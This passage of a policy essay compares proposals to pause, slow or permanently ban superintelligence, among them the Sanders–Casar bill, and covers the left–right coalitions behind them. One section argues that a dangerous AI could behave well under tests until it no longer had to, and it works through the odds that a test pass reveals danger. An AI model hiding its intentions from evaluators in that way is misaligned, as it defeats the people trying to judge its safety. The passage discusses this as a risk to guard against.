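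An accurate brain emulation would presumably have interests of its own. Benson-Tilsen's list of the practical advantages of emulations includes researchers' ability to inspect everything inside them, rerun the same computation, test alterations side by side and start extra copies. If the emulated person were conscious, this would be surveillance and experimentation, possibly without consent. An employer could copy a willing worker a thousand times and erase any copy that asked for time off. Djbinder leaves moral status out of the analysis but admits that training a cheaper AI on an emulation might mean putting a person through years of experience to collect data.

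Someone who thinks computers cannot be conscious will not mind using emulated brains as a safety tool, but will also have little reason to want to be uploaded. Anyone who hopes to survive as an upload is assuming that emulations are people, and if they also want to use emulations for AI safety, they have to explain what rights those emulations would have.

### How long the halt would have to hold

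Both plans depend on a halt that lasts for decades. If the halt has a constant 2% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting 25 years and a 45% chance of lasting 40. At 5% a year, the chance of lasting 25 years falls to 28%, and at 10% it falls to 7%. The yearly risk must be below about 2.7% for the halt to have a better than even chance of lasting 25 years.

Some of the work would be useful even if the halt ended early. More capable 20-year-olds could help quickly, and a better understanding of the brain might improve medicine. But an enhanced child who is eight when the halt collapses would be too young to contribute, and the technical progress that makes a halt harder to enforce would have continued in the meantime.

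At the current death rate, about 1.5 billion people would die during a 25-year halt. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the search for cures can continue through medical research and narrowly focused AI. For people who would die before a cure arrives, they recommend brain preservation, which they think offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence.

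## A temporary halt or a permanent ban

Halting AI development until enhanced children grow up makes sense only to people who expect the halt to end. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this, but others who want development to stop hope it never restarts. The two groups could support the same treaty for decades and discover their disagreement only when somebody proposed lifting it.

### Four positions on stopping

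A short pause halts development for weeks or months, or at most a year or two, so that people can catch up on a particular piece of work. For example, a company might hold back its next model until engineers have improved its security. Supporters usually expect development to resume with better precautions.

A conditional ban lasts until conditions that its supporters set in advance are met, so it could become permanent. The Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal of October 2025, called for a ban of this kind. The conditions might concern evidence, such as wide agreement among scientists that people could control superintelligence, or consent, such as a vote.

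An open-ended ban sets no end date and no conditions for lifting it, though its supporters still want superintelligence eventually. The clearest example is the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want. They would leave the decision to restart to people who understand the problem better than anyone does today, perhaps because those people are more intelligent.

Supporters of a permanent ban never want superintelligence to be built. Bill Joy's relinquishment was an early proposal of this kind. An open-ended ban and a permanent one could have identical wording, because they differ in how their supporters would react to good evidence that a superintelligence was safe.

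### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei's proposals are milder than any of these bans. In September 2026 he called for a slower pace that might gain an extra year or two. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlined a possible law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and observe a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model to train its successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) adds that the government could block unsafe models and that companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

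Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that it is possible to build AI safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His hopes for medical treatments also play a part, since a halt would delay them. He began as a biologist looking for treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected him and his family, and joined the AI field in 2014 because he had come to think AI would be the best way to speed up that work.

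Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security. The National reports that Amodei would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. The company that bears the cost of the pause therefore also judges whether there has been enough progress to end it, and it had listed its shares on the Nasdaq less than two weeks earlier.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they give human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future. They still think it imperative to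 keep building smarter AI, so "never" applies to the case where every way of building superintelligence would mean losing control.

OpenAI's first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. It would compare models using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Developers could agree not to train a model below a certain perplexity until their monitoring had improved. But later training can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so developers would have to rely heavily on the other evaluations.

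The limits could rise as safeguards improve and as human capabilities grow. If genetic or other enhancement made people cleverer, OpenAI would presumably accept more capable AI.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a plan in July 2026 for a much longer delay. Axios' *First look* reports that its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Thomas Larsen, both of whom had worked on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI development going badly. The six do not think people can prevent superintelligence, but they think the United States and China could agree to a verified slowdown that puts it off until 2040. Companies in several countries would keep building more capable systems, but slowly, and would share everything except the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work.

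A delay from 2026 to 2040 would last 14 years, during which about 870 million people would die at present rates. In Bostrom's basic model, a wait of that length is best if the risk today is about 80% and research removes a tenth of it each year. The plan is too short for waiting for enhanced humans, since a child conceived this autumn would be 13 in 2040. A fixed date has the advantage that nobody can move it by arguing about whether conditions hold. But if researchers have not made superintelligence safe by then, the plan's supporters would have to choose between extending the delay and accepting the risk.

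Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, puts less weight on timing. He wants governments to close the "gates" to AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and able to do almost anything, and to encourage powerful tools that people control. He worries about creating what amounts to a new species that replaces us. He cites other things that societies have limited or rejected as precedents, including weapons of mass destruction and the bioengineering of humans. The last example would trouble supporters of an open-ended ban who want genetically enhanced researchers to solve alignment during the ban.

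### The Sanders and Casar bill

On 23 September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled a bill that combines a temporary halt with a permanent one. Sanders had announced the plan on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

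Under the bill, developers of the most advanced AI would have to stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, gives no circumstances in which the department could lift the ban, and says the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that was built. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) says that companies could lose their authorisation to operate, and that the ban would cover acquiring or distributing a superintelligence as well as developing one.

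Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, above that figure, so the pause would affect much more than a few experimental projects. Casar says it would not cover all AI, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

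The scope of the permanent ban depends on how superintelligence is defined. The sponsors' summary defines it as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could easily be modified to reach that level. The definition also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, gives a narrower definition, under which a system must exceed human ability.

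The scope of the permanent ban depends heavily on whether the law includes the word "match". On the day Sanders announced his plan, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Axios reports that Brockman thought it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If the law includes "match", the ban could apply to products that people already use. It might also forbid brain emulation, one of the transhumanists' own goals. A faithful emulation of a human brain would match human performance by design, so a court that regarded it as an AI system would have to treat it as a banned superintelligence, even if the person it copied had ordinary abilities.

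The bill would also prohibit systems with what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Regulators would need to decide how much ability to deceive should count, since a chatbot that can write a detective story can already mislead people to some degree.

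The sponsors' slogans describe a different ban from the one in their bill. Bernie Sanders's Senate office quoted Casar as asking Congress to ban AI systems that are "too powerful to control", and Sanders spoke of systems that humanity cannot fully control. A ban on those terms would allow a superintelligence that people had learned to control, but the bill would still prohibit it because it defines superintelligence mostly by what it can do.

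The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and had not moved by early December. On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency, though only the president can formally declare one. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reports that Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January, after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November's elections. A majority can give the bill hearings and perhaps a vote. But President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", could veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber.

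Some people who worry about superintelligence have also declined to support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that he wanted "a more measured approach". He has called for an enforceable agreement between Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president.

The table sets the main proposals side by side.

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | What would end it |
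|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2026 | Nothing entirely, but development would slow | An extra year or two | The passage of time |
| Amodei, November 2026 | The use of a frontier model to train its successors | 60 to 90 days | The passage of time, with safety thresholds for further advances |
| Anthropic's own delay | Training of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety and security |
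| OpenAI | Development beyond an agreed margin over human abilities | No date | Better safeguards and more capable people |
| AI Futures Project | Fast and secret development | Until 2040 | The date, after a slow and open approach |
| Sanders and Casar, pause | Development of advanced AI | No date | A working department with rules and reviews |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Development of superintelligence everywhere | No date | A later decision, once people can build it safely |
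| Aguirre | AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general | Lasting limits, like those on weapons of mass destruction | A decision by governments to reopen the gates |
| Sanders and Casar, ban | Superintelligence | Permanently | Only a new act of Congress |

### Why "never" looks like a disaster

Many people in AI safety would regard a permanent ban as a catastrophe, even if it killed no one. Bostrom took this view of a permanent halt in 2002 because he thought it would keep humanity from reaching most of its potential.

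This argument assumes that a better future can be lost without anyone being worse off than today. People who take the impersonal view readily accept this. On a person-affecting view, people not yet born cannot lose a future they never had, so the case against a permanent ban has to rest on the loss to people now alive who would have wanted a longer life.

It also assumes that banning superintelligence would stop most other progress, but medicine, space travel and genetic engineering could all continue. Someone who thinks people could defeat ageing in two centuries without superintelligence might find a permanent ban disappointing but tolerable. The ban looks much worse to someone who thinks these problems are too hard for human brains, and even worse if the law also forbids emulated brains.

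Toby Ord's idea of a "long reflection" gives a different reason for wanting a halt to end. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, this period begins once humanity has made itself safe from existential risk, and people put off irreversible actions until it is over. Building a superintelligence before the reflection, or banning it irrevocably, could settle the matter too early. Under such a ban, a civilisation that reflected for three hundred years and decided that it wanted superintelligence would be unable to have it. The reflection might also end with a decision never to build one, and it is hard to see how Ord could object if the reasoning was good.

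How bad "never" is depends on how good life would be without superintelligence. Call the value of a future with a safe superintelligence 1, extinction 0, and a permanently human future v. Launching at a risk p is worth 1 − p on average, so it beats a permanent ban only if

1 − p > v.

Someone who sets v at 0.9 should launch only if the risk is below 10%. Someone who sets it at 0.01, because they think nearly all the value lies in what posthumans would do, should prefer launching at a 98% risk to never launching.

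Few people face exactly that choice, because they can halt and launch later. But suppose a halt would lower the risk from 50% to 10%, and there is a chance q that nobody ever ends it. The halt is then worth

(1 − q) × 0.9 + q × v.

With v at 0.01, a halt is worth more than the 0.5 from launching now if q is below about 45%. If the risk today is only 20%, the halt is worthwhile only when q is below about 11%. So people with the highest hopes for posthumanity can still favour a long halt if they think the danger is great, but they have reason to ask how it would end. People who put v at 0.9 need not care whether the halt is temporary, because the formula gives 0.9 whatever q is.

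These calculations leave out the people who die during the wait. They also treat v as measurable, although disagreement about v is a large part of the dispute.

### The case for never

One argument for a permanent ban is that no test could show a superintelligence to be safe. A dangerous machine that understood its situation would behave well until it no longer had to, so it would pass the same tests as a safe one. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a safe one always passes. If a dangerous one passes only one time in ten, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 50% to about 9%. If it recognises the test and passes nine times in ten, a pass lowers the chance only to about 47%.

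This is a good reason to distrust tests of behaviour. But Amodei also wants researchers to examine what is happening inside a model, which might be harder for a machine to fake. Researchers might one day prove that a system has certain properties before switching it on, as engineers do for some simple software. Nobody can do this now for anything like a superintelligence, and perhaps nobody ever will, but the case for a permanent ban depends on the stronger claim that nobody ever could. Someone who is sure only about present methods should want a conditional ban.

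Altman and Brockman give a stronger version of the argument, although they draw a different conclusion from it. According to A News, OpenAI warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be difficult to control if it far exceeded human understanding. If so, solving alignment might not be enough, because nobody could check whether the system still followed those intentions.

The second argument is that a company that launches a superintelligence risks the lives of people who have never heard of it, and no one has given it the right to do so. Häggström relies on the same point when he objects that Bostrom's model ignores consent.

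People accept some risks that others impose on them. Airliners fly over houses whose owners never agreed to it, and hardly anyone thinks this is wrong, because the risk is tiny and the benefits are widespread. If researchers cut the risk from superintelligence to a similar level, the objection that people never consented to it would be much weaker. That objection supports a permanent ban only for someone who thinks that no risk of extinction is small enough, or that the risk can never fall that far. A permanent ban also affects people who have not agreed to it, including patients who would gladly take the risk. Still, exposing a person to a risk of death is morally different from declining to build something that might have saved them, and most legal systems recognise the difference.

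The last argument is that ordinary human life is enough. People who believe this may welcome cures for cancer and still see no need for successors cleverer than us. Evidence of safety would not change their minds, and could even worry them more, since a well-behaved superintelligence would be more likely to take over what people do. Aguirre's fear of a species that replaces humans partly reflects this view. In an October 2026 column in *The Atlantic*, as summarised by the Ukrainian outlet Inshe TV, Sanders endorses Pope Leo XIV's warning that humanity must never be replaced or surpassed. He also traces the plans of Musk, Altman and other technology leaders to transhumanism, which he calls a once marginal ideology in Silicon Valley.

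A transhumanist can reply that eighty years is not enough for someone who is dying. This is a reason to want better medicine, which a supporter of a permanent ban can also want. The two disagree about whether medicine would advance quickly enough without superintelligence, and whether a much longer life would still be worth having in a world run by smarter minds.

### A pause that nobody ends

The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill ends when a new department has its rules and reviews in place. That could take much longer if Congress underfunded the department or lawsuits held up the rules. Officials would also have a reason to delay, because people would blame them for approving a system that caused a disaster but could not identify the patients who died because of a delay. Yudkowsky made this complaint about the Food and Drug Administration in 2008, although the case for slowness is much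 stronger when one mistake could kill everybody.

A long halt would also change who was available to argue for ending it, so it could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. AI companies would move into other products or close, and researchers would find other jobs. After thirty years, few voters would remember wanting superintelligence, and an international inspectorate would have staff and budgets that depended on the halt.

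A law could reduce the danger of a temporary ban becoming permanent by expiring after, say, ten years unless legislators renewed it. The default would then favour development. A deadlocked legislature could let the ban lapse while it was still needed, and a company that expected this could prepare for it. Legislators could instead review the ban every few years and keep it in force until they voted to end it. They would then have to look at the evidence, but the ban would continue if they did nothing.

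The halts that companies have tried so far are more likely to end too early than to become permanent. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and by the end of November it was citing the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. Anthropic's delay will last six weeks unless the company extends it. A company that pauses alone loses ground every day, so it has a strong reason to resume early. A treaty that binds every competitor would remove much of this pressure, which is why the fear of a permanent halt applies mainly to the strongest proposals.

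Someone who fears both dangers has to decide which is nearer. At present no government has imposed a halt, while the companies that have paused want to resume. Opposing a first halt because it might become permanent seems premature to anyone who thinks the risk is high, though it is reasonable to ask that the text include a way to end it.

### Permanent for the time being

Several supporters of the Sanders and Casar bill seem to want a shorter ban than the bill provides. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said, "A ban on superintelligence development would be a positive change for the foreseeable future". He thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the present path. The Los Angeles Times also quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong"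 and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Someone who believes it could go extremely right might well want to develop it later, when the risk is lower.

It is hard to tell whether Sanders wants a temporary halt or a permanent ban. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, quotes him as allowing that the experts' fears may be misplaced and saying that he would "rather be safe than sorry". That reason could cease to apply if AI became safer. According to Inshe TV's summary of his *Atlantic* column, the pause and the ban would both last until a federal body guaranteed that the technology was safe, though the summary may have conflated the two halves of the bill. But the column's objection to replacing humanity would remain even if AI were safe, and Sanders appears to hold both views.

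A person can honestly support a permanent ban while wanting it only for now. In American law, a permanent ban lasts until Congress repeals it, a point Landes makes about this bill. A person might therefore read "permanent" as "until we change our minds", and prefer it to a conditional ban because a condition gives companies something to lobby about. If the law ended the ban once experts agreed superintelligence was safe, companies would have a strong reason to fund experts who would say it was.

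The difference would still matter to a foreign government. If China's leaders thought American support for a ban would disappear as soon as American researchers claimed to have solved alignment, they would have a reason to keep their own researchers and chips ready. A published condition for lifting the ban in both countries might reassure them more than a promise of permanence from people who did not mean it. Sanders compares an agreement with China to the nuclear treaty between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and parties to such a treaty need to know what would justify leaving it.

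The distinction could also matter in domestic politics. A researcher who backs the permanent ban while privately expecting it to be lifted may find in 2045 that the other supporters intended it to be permanent.

### Two camps and the missing question

In October 2025, Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, divided the AI safety community into two camps. One wants to race to superintelligence safely. Its members tend to say that superintelligence is inevitable, because of competition between companies or with China, and that their company or country should build it first. The other does not want to race, because racing could lead to extinction, loss of control or tyranny.

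The division is useful for sorting people by what they would do this year. Amodei's supporters and Yudkowsky's are on opposite sides, though both want ageing defeated. The division is less useful for predicting what people would do later, because the camp that opposes a race includes both Yudkowsky, who hopes for posthumans, and people who would be horrified by them. Members of the AI Futures Project fit neither camp well, since they accept that superintelligence is coming but want it to come slowly and with rivals cooperating.

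People would divide differently if asked whether they would want superintelligence if everyone agreed it was safe. Yudkowsky and Amodei would both say yes. Someone who thinks ordinary human life is enough would say no, even if they shared Yudkowsky's opposition to a race to build it.

The polls that campaigners cite do not measure whether people want a temporary halt or a permanent ban. Giella reports a Politico poll in which about two out of three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Sanders's column cited figures of 91% who think AI needs safeguards, 74% who do not trust the heads of AI companies, and 73% who fear that the technology could threaten human survival. Someone who gave all of these answers could want a six-week pause, a fifty-year treaty or a permanent ban.

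Other results measure opposition to data centres. Gallup found that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area. In the November elections, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres according to Giella, or about 33 of 45 according to Landes. Landes says the voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, so some of them may have no opinion about superintelligence.

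A poll could separate supporters of a temporary halt from supporters of a permanent ban. It would ask people whether they want to prohibit superintelligence now, and then ask those who say yes whether they would lift the ban if most scientists in the field concluded that people could control it. Politicians could then tell whether a treaty with an exit condition would lose some of the public's support.

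## Working with allies who oppose the technology itself

Campaigners for a halt have worked together without first establishing whether they agree about lifting it. In 2026 people from MIRI and other AI safety groups signed the same document as trade unions, evangelical leaders and Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist who hosts the right-wing programme *War Room*. Some of these allies would object to a posthuman future even if it were safe.

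### Three joint efforts in 2026

In January the Future of Life Institute invited about 90 political, religious and civic leaders to a Marriott in New Orleans. None of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. Church leaders and conservative academics sat next to union representatives, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, republished this opening of a report from The Verge.

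The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute released on 4 March. The published text has 33 principles, under headings on human control, concentration of power, "the human experience", liberty and the responsibility of AI companies. NPR also counted 33, but AFP counted 34 in a report carried by the newspaper Dawn. The website lists 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories, though a few names appear twice.

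Besides Bannon, the signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI. Beatrice Ekers of the Foresight Institute, which had hosted the workshop on davidad's uploading plan, also signed. Signing commits them to little. In the PDF edition of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, and the preamble carries the institute's name alone.

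On 18 May a conservative group called Humans First published an open letter to Trump, signed by more than 60 of his supporters. They wanted the government to test and approve the most powerful AI models before release, and compared this to controls on nuclear material and the certification of aircraft. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Bannon, Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, and dozens of pastors and regional activists among the signatories.

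This was much less than a halt, but more than the White House would accept. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reported that even officials who favoured testing had backed away from requiring approval. Four days later, Fortune published *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026).

The Future of Life Institute then held a day-long Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September for nearly 300 people. Sanders spoke, followed by Bannon. Scripps News also lists Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic Archbishop of San Francisco, and members of Congress from both parties. Parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots also attended.

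### Disagreements already in the open

Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China in front of the same audience. Sanders hoped that Trump and Xi would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and knowledge, and to send home every Chinese national in an American laboratory, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), an NPR report.

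A government could try both policies. The United States, for example, restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating limits on missiles. But a treaty on AI would probably need inspectors in Chinese data centres, and Beijing has little reason to admit them while Washington is expelling Chinese citizens.

They also disagreed about who should act. Sanders announced a bill that he and Casar would unveil the following week, while Bannon told the audience that the remedy "has to be executive action". Bannon's plan depends on Trump, who the day before had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Sanders called the president's ignorance on the subject embarrassing.

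Not everyone on the right shares Bannon's view of China. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who signed both the declaration and the Humans First letter, spoke to American conservatives in September 2025 and posted the text as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025). He argued that the United States and China are racing off a cliff, not towards a prize, and that once both governments saw this, neither would be tempted to cheat on a worldwide ban. His position is much closer to MIRI's than to Bannon's.

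Humans First has already tried and failed once to unite left and right. It grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, and in March 2026 it brought together dozens of New Yorkers of different politics in a church hall. Joe Allen, a former *War Room* correspondent, represented the right. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers, was known for his work in the Sunrise Movement, which opposed Trump. A month later the group relaunched as a conservative organisation under Amy Kremer, who had helped to organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said that left and right work in completely different ways and don't even use the same vocabulary. By her account, these differences ended the partnership before anybody had to argue about superintelligence.

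### Jobs, children and electricity bills

The AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, added its own statement to the declaration through its Tech Institute. The statement calls work essential to human dignity and does not accept that AI adoption is inevitable. Evangelical leaders who wrote to Trump in 2025 made a similar point. Time's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* includes the claim that virtually every religious tradition warns against a world where nobody needs to work. Many transhumanists hope for such a world. Yudkowsky wanted machines to take over the drudgery, and Bostrom wrote a book about what people would do afterwards.

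The unions and the researchers also disagree about AI's abilities. The AFL-CIO statement stresses AI's limitations and says it cannot replace the hands-on experience many jobs require. Researchers who fear superintelligence expect it to exceed people at nearly everything. A union official who thinks the companies are exaggerating what AI can do and a researcher who thinks they are playing down the danger can support the same law, but they would interpret the next impressive model very differently.

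Others at the Assembly had narrower aims. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, wants Congress to protect children from social media as well as AI. In *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026), she says parents like her would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good one on children's online safety. Weingarten praised an agreement in which Microsoft promised teachers' unions that it would protect students' data.

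Many of Trump's supporters oppose data centres near their homes, and in September the House was preparing to vote on a bill to shield households from the resulting energy costs. Congress could satisfy all these people without slowing the development of superintelligence.

The researchers are in a weak position here because the public's main fears are different from theirs. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk below job losses and harm to relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If the coalition wins something, it will probably be on one of the more popular issues, and some members might then leave. The coalition's leaders can only guess how many would stay, and that number matters more to MIRI than to the parents or the unions.

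### What a halt would be for

The declaration's signatories want superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably, and until there is strong public support. People who expect those conditions never to be met can sign it alongside people who hope to see them met in forty years. In the poll behind Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), 69% of 1,004 likely voters agreed with the declaration's wording and 9% disagreed. Like the other polls that campaigners cite, this one does not show how many of those who agreed would ever want the prohibition lifted.

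Miller's talk shows how deep the difference could go. He began with extinction but said many listeners seem oddly unconcerned by it, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if the AI industry succeeded and everyone survived. He predicted that superintelligence would end paid work for good and leave families living on welfare. He also predicted that young people would prefer artificial partners to human ones and that AI's admirers would treat it as a god.

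Miller's objections would stand even if a superintelligence were shown to be safe, because he objects to the good outcome itself. He called superintelligence a false god, and Fortune uses the same phrase to describe how many religious Christians see AI.

Miller wants people to ostracise anyone who tries to build the technology. That would make the declaration's first condition, a scientific consensus on safety, harder to meet, because many of the scientists who would have to report that consensus are people he wants shunned.

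MIRI's leaders hold nearly the opposite view of a good outcome from allies who oppose the technology itself. In a 2024 footnote, MIRI wrote that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic". Bannon is harder to place. He told the Assembly that AI could be a great technology and that "we need time", which sounds more like support for a pause than for Sanders's permanent ban.

The disagreements that NPR, Axios and Scripps reported among the speakers were about China and tactics. The argument over whether to lift a halt has mostly yet to happen, though the opposing positions have already been published.

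### Enhancement and embryo selection

Joe Allen criticized transhumanism before he co-founded Humans First. In Blaze Media's *The cyborg future is coming*, he defines transhumanism as the drive to use science and technology "to go beyond the human", and the article traces its influence on reproductive technology. In *Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*, Pageau (2025) introduces a conversation with Allen about "the myth of the disembodied mind". An uploaded person would be a disembodied mind, or at least a mind with a simulated body.

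Yudkowsky and Soares want people to go beyond human limits, since they are counting on enhanced people to solve alignment. A footnote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* mentions uploading as one way to enhance people. Allen and Bourgon have signed the same declaration.

None of the 33 principles mentions embryo selection, genetic engineering, brain implants or life extension. The closest passage is in the preamble, where the Future of Life Institute condemns "an influential fringe" that advocates "altering or replacing humanity itself". Anyone hoping to raise a generation of people with IQs above 200 wants to alter humanity on most readings of that phrase. The preamble is the institute's own, so Bourgon did not have to endorse it, but an ally who read the whole page could easily assume that he had.

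Some of Yudkowsky's remarks about children would alarm religious allies. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, an essay by the philosopher Émile Torres, quotes him asking whether it would be ethical to have ordinary children once transhuman children were possible. He compared having ordinary children then to deliberately having a severely disabled child. In the same passage, he was willing to let existing adults take eternal youth and refuse any upgrade to their brains. That would reassure some people about their own future, but not about their grandchildren's.

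The division is not simply between researchers and churches. Lichdar, a LessWrong user and PauseAI member who once identified as a transhumanist, now despises AI and would rather die than see a world without biological life. Of Byrnes's four visions of success, Lichdar chose two, enhanced human brains and not building AI. Lichdar argues that people whose minds remain in bodies would still value love and family, while digital copies would evolve under different pressures and lose them. Lichdar also calls biological enhancement the best option, partly because enhanced people might see the sense in holding AI back. So at least one PauseAI member would accept enhanced children but reject uploading, which MIRI's footnote gives as its example.

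According to Miller, Allen interviewed Soares about extinction risk in 2025, so the two are at least on speaking terms. A direct clash between their organisations over embryos is a prediction, but it is easy to imagine because clinics can already screen embryos and legislators can already regulate them.

### The ban on legal personhood

One of the declaration's principles is that no AI system may receive legal personhood and that "AI systems should not be designed such that they deserve personhood". Allen told The Verge he was surprised how quickly people in New Orleans agreed on points like this. Even the declaration's least popular position had the approval of 94% of those present.

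A small number of researchers work on AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that people ought to respect. Their concern is compatible with more of the principle than one might expect. Legal personhood doesn't depend on the capacity to feel, since companies are legal persons. The law also forbids cruelty to dogs without making them legal persons, and legislators could protect AI systems from mistreatment in the same way. Many people who worry about digital suffering would also welcome the rule on design, because the surest way to avoid wronging AI systems that have experiences or interests is not to build them.

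The conflict would come if a company broke the design rule, on purpose or by accident, and built a system that deserved personhood when the law forbade anyone to grant it. This is close to the mistake Moorhouse and MacAskill warned about, of treating digital minds as mere software.

An emulated brain is the hardest case. If a court counted it as an AI system, someone who had paid to survive as an upload might be unable to own property or sue to prevent their own deletion. Lichdar, who calls uploads undead copies, might think this proper. Someone who regards uploading as a form of medicine would think this left a patient without legal protection.

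Another principle is that an AI "should not claim experiences it lacks". This sensibly rules out a chatbot pretending to have had a lonely childhood. But nobody has a reliable test for experience, so a company could train a system to deny having any, and nobody could tell whether the denial was true.

### Whether to talk about the hopes

Researchers with transhumanist hopes can state them and risk losing their new allies, or leave them out and risk being accused of hiding them. Torres makes that accusation in the Truthdig essay, arguing that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out the worldview behind it. According to Torres, a reader would take the title to mean that nobody should ever build superintelligence, when the book opposes building it only until people know how to do so safely. As evidence, Torres quotes MIRI's footnote about the tragedy of never building it.

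Torres also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of using "humanity" in an unusual sense that includes posthuman descendants. Torres says the two men would not call it human extinction if *Homo sapiens* died out after creating such descendants. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable way, to get superintelligences that care about each other and have fun. Yudkowsky added that people do not face this choice.

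The charge of concealment is only partly fair. Torres's evidence comes from public interviews and a published report, and Yudkowsky and Soares have described their transhumanist hopes online. They left these hopes out of the place where most people would look for them, but they didn't keep them secret. Torres's claim that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence as quickly as possible is less convincing, because the halt they propose would probably last for decades.

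The point about vocabulary is stronger. Bannon's audience presumably takes "human" to mean people like themselves, and in a movement that calls itself pro-human, a disagreement over what the word means would be hard to explain away later.

From the right, The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accuses effective altruists of building Humans First and disguising it as a popular uprising. The article names two Center for AI Safety employees who incorporated the group and criticizes the group for not mentioning them on its website. Kremer replied in the Washington Examiner that the group had become independent before she joined and had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose foundation had funded the centre.

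The link to the centre seems solid, because Ornstein, the organiser from the church hall, signed the declaration under the centre's name. The Dossier gives much less support for its claim that the real purpose is censorship.

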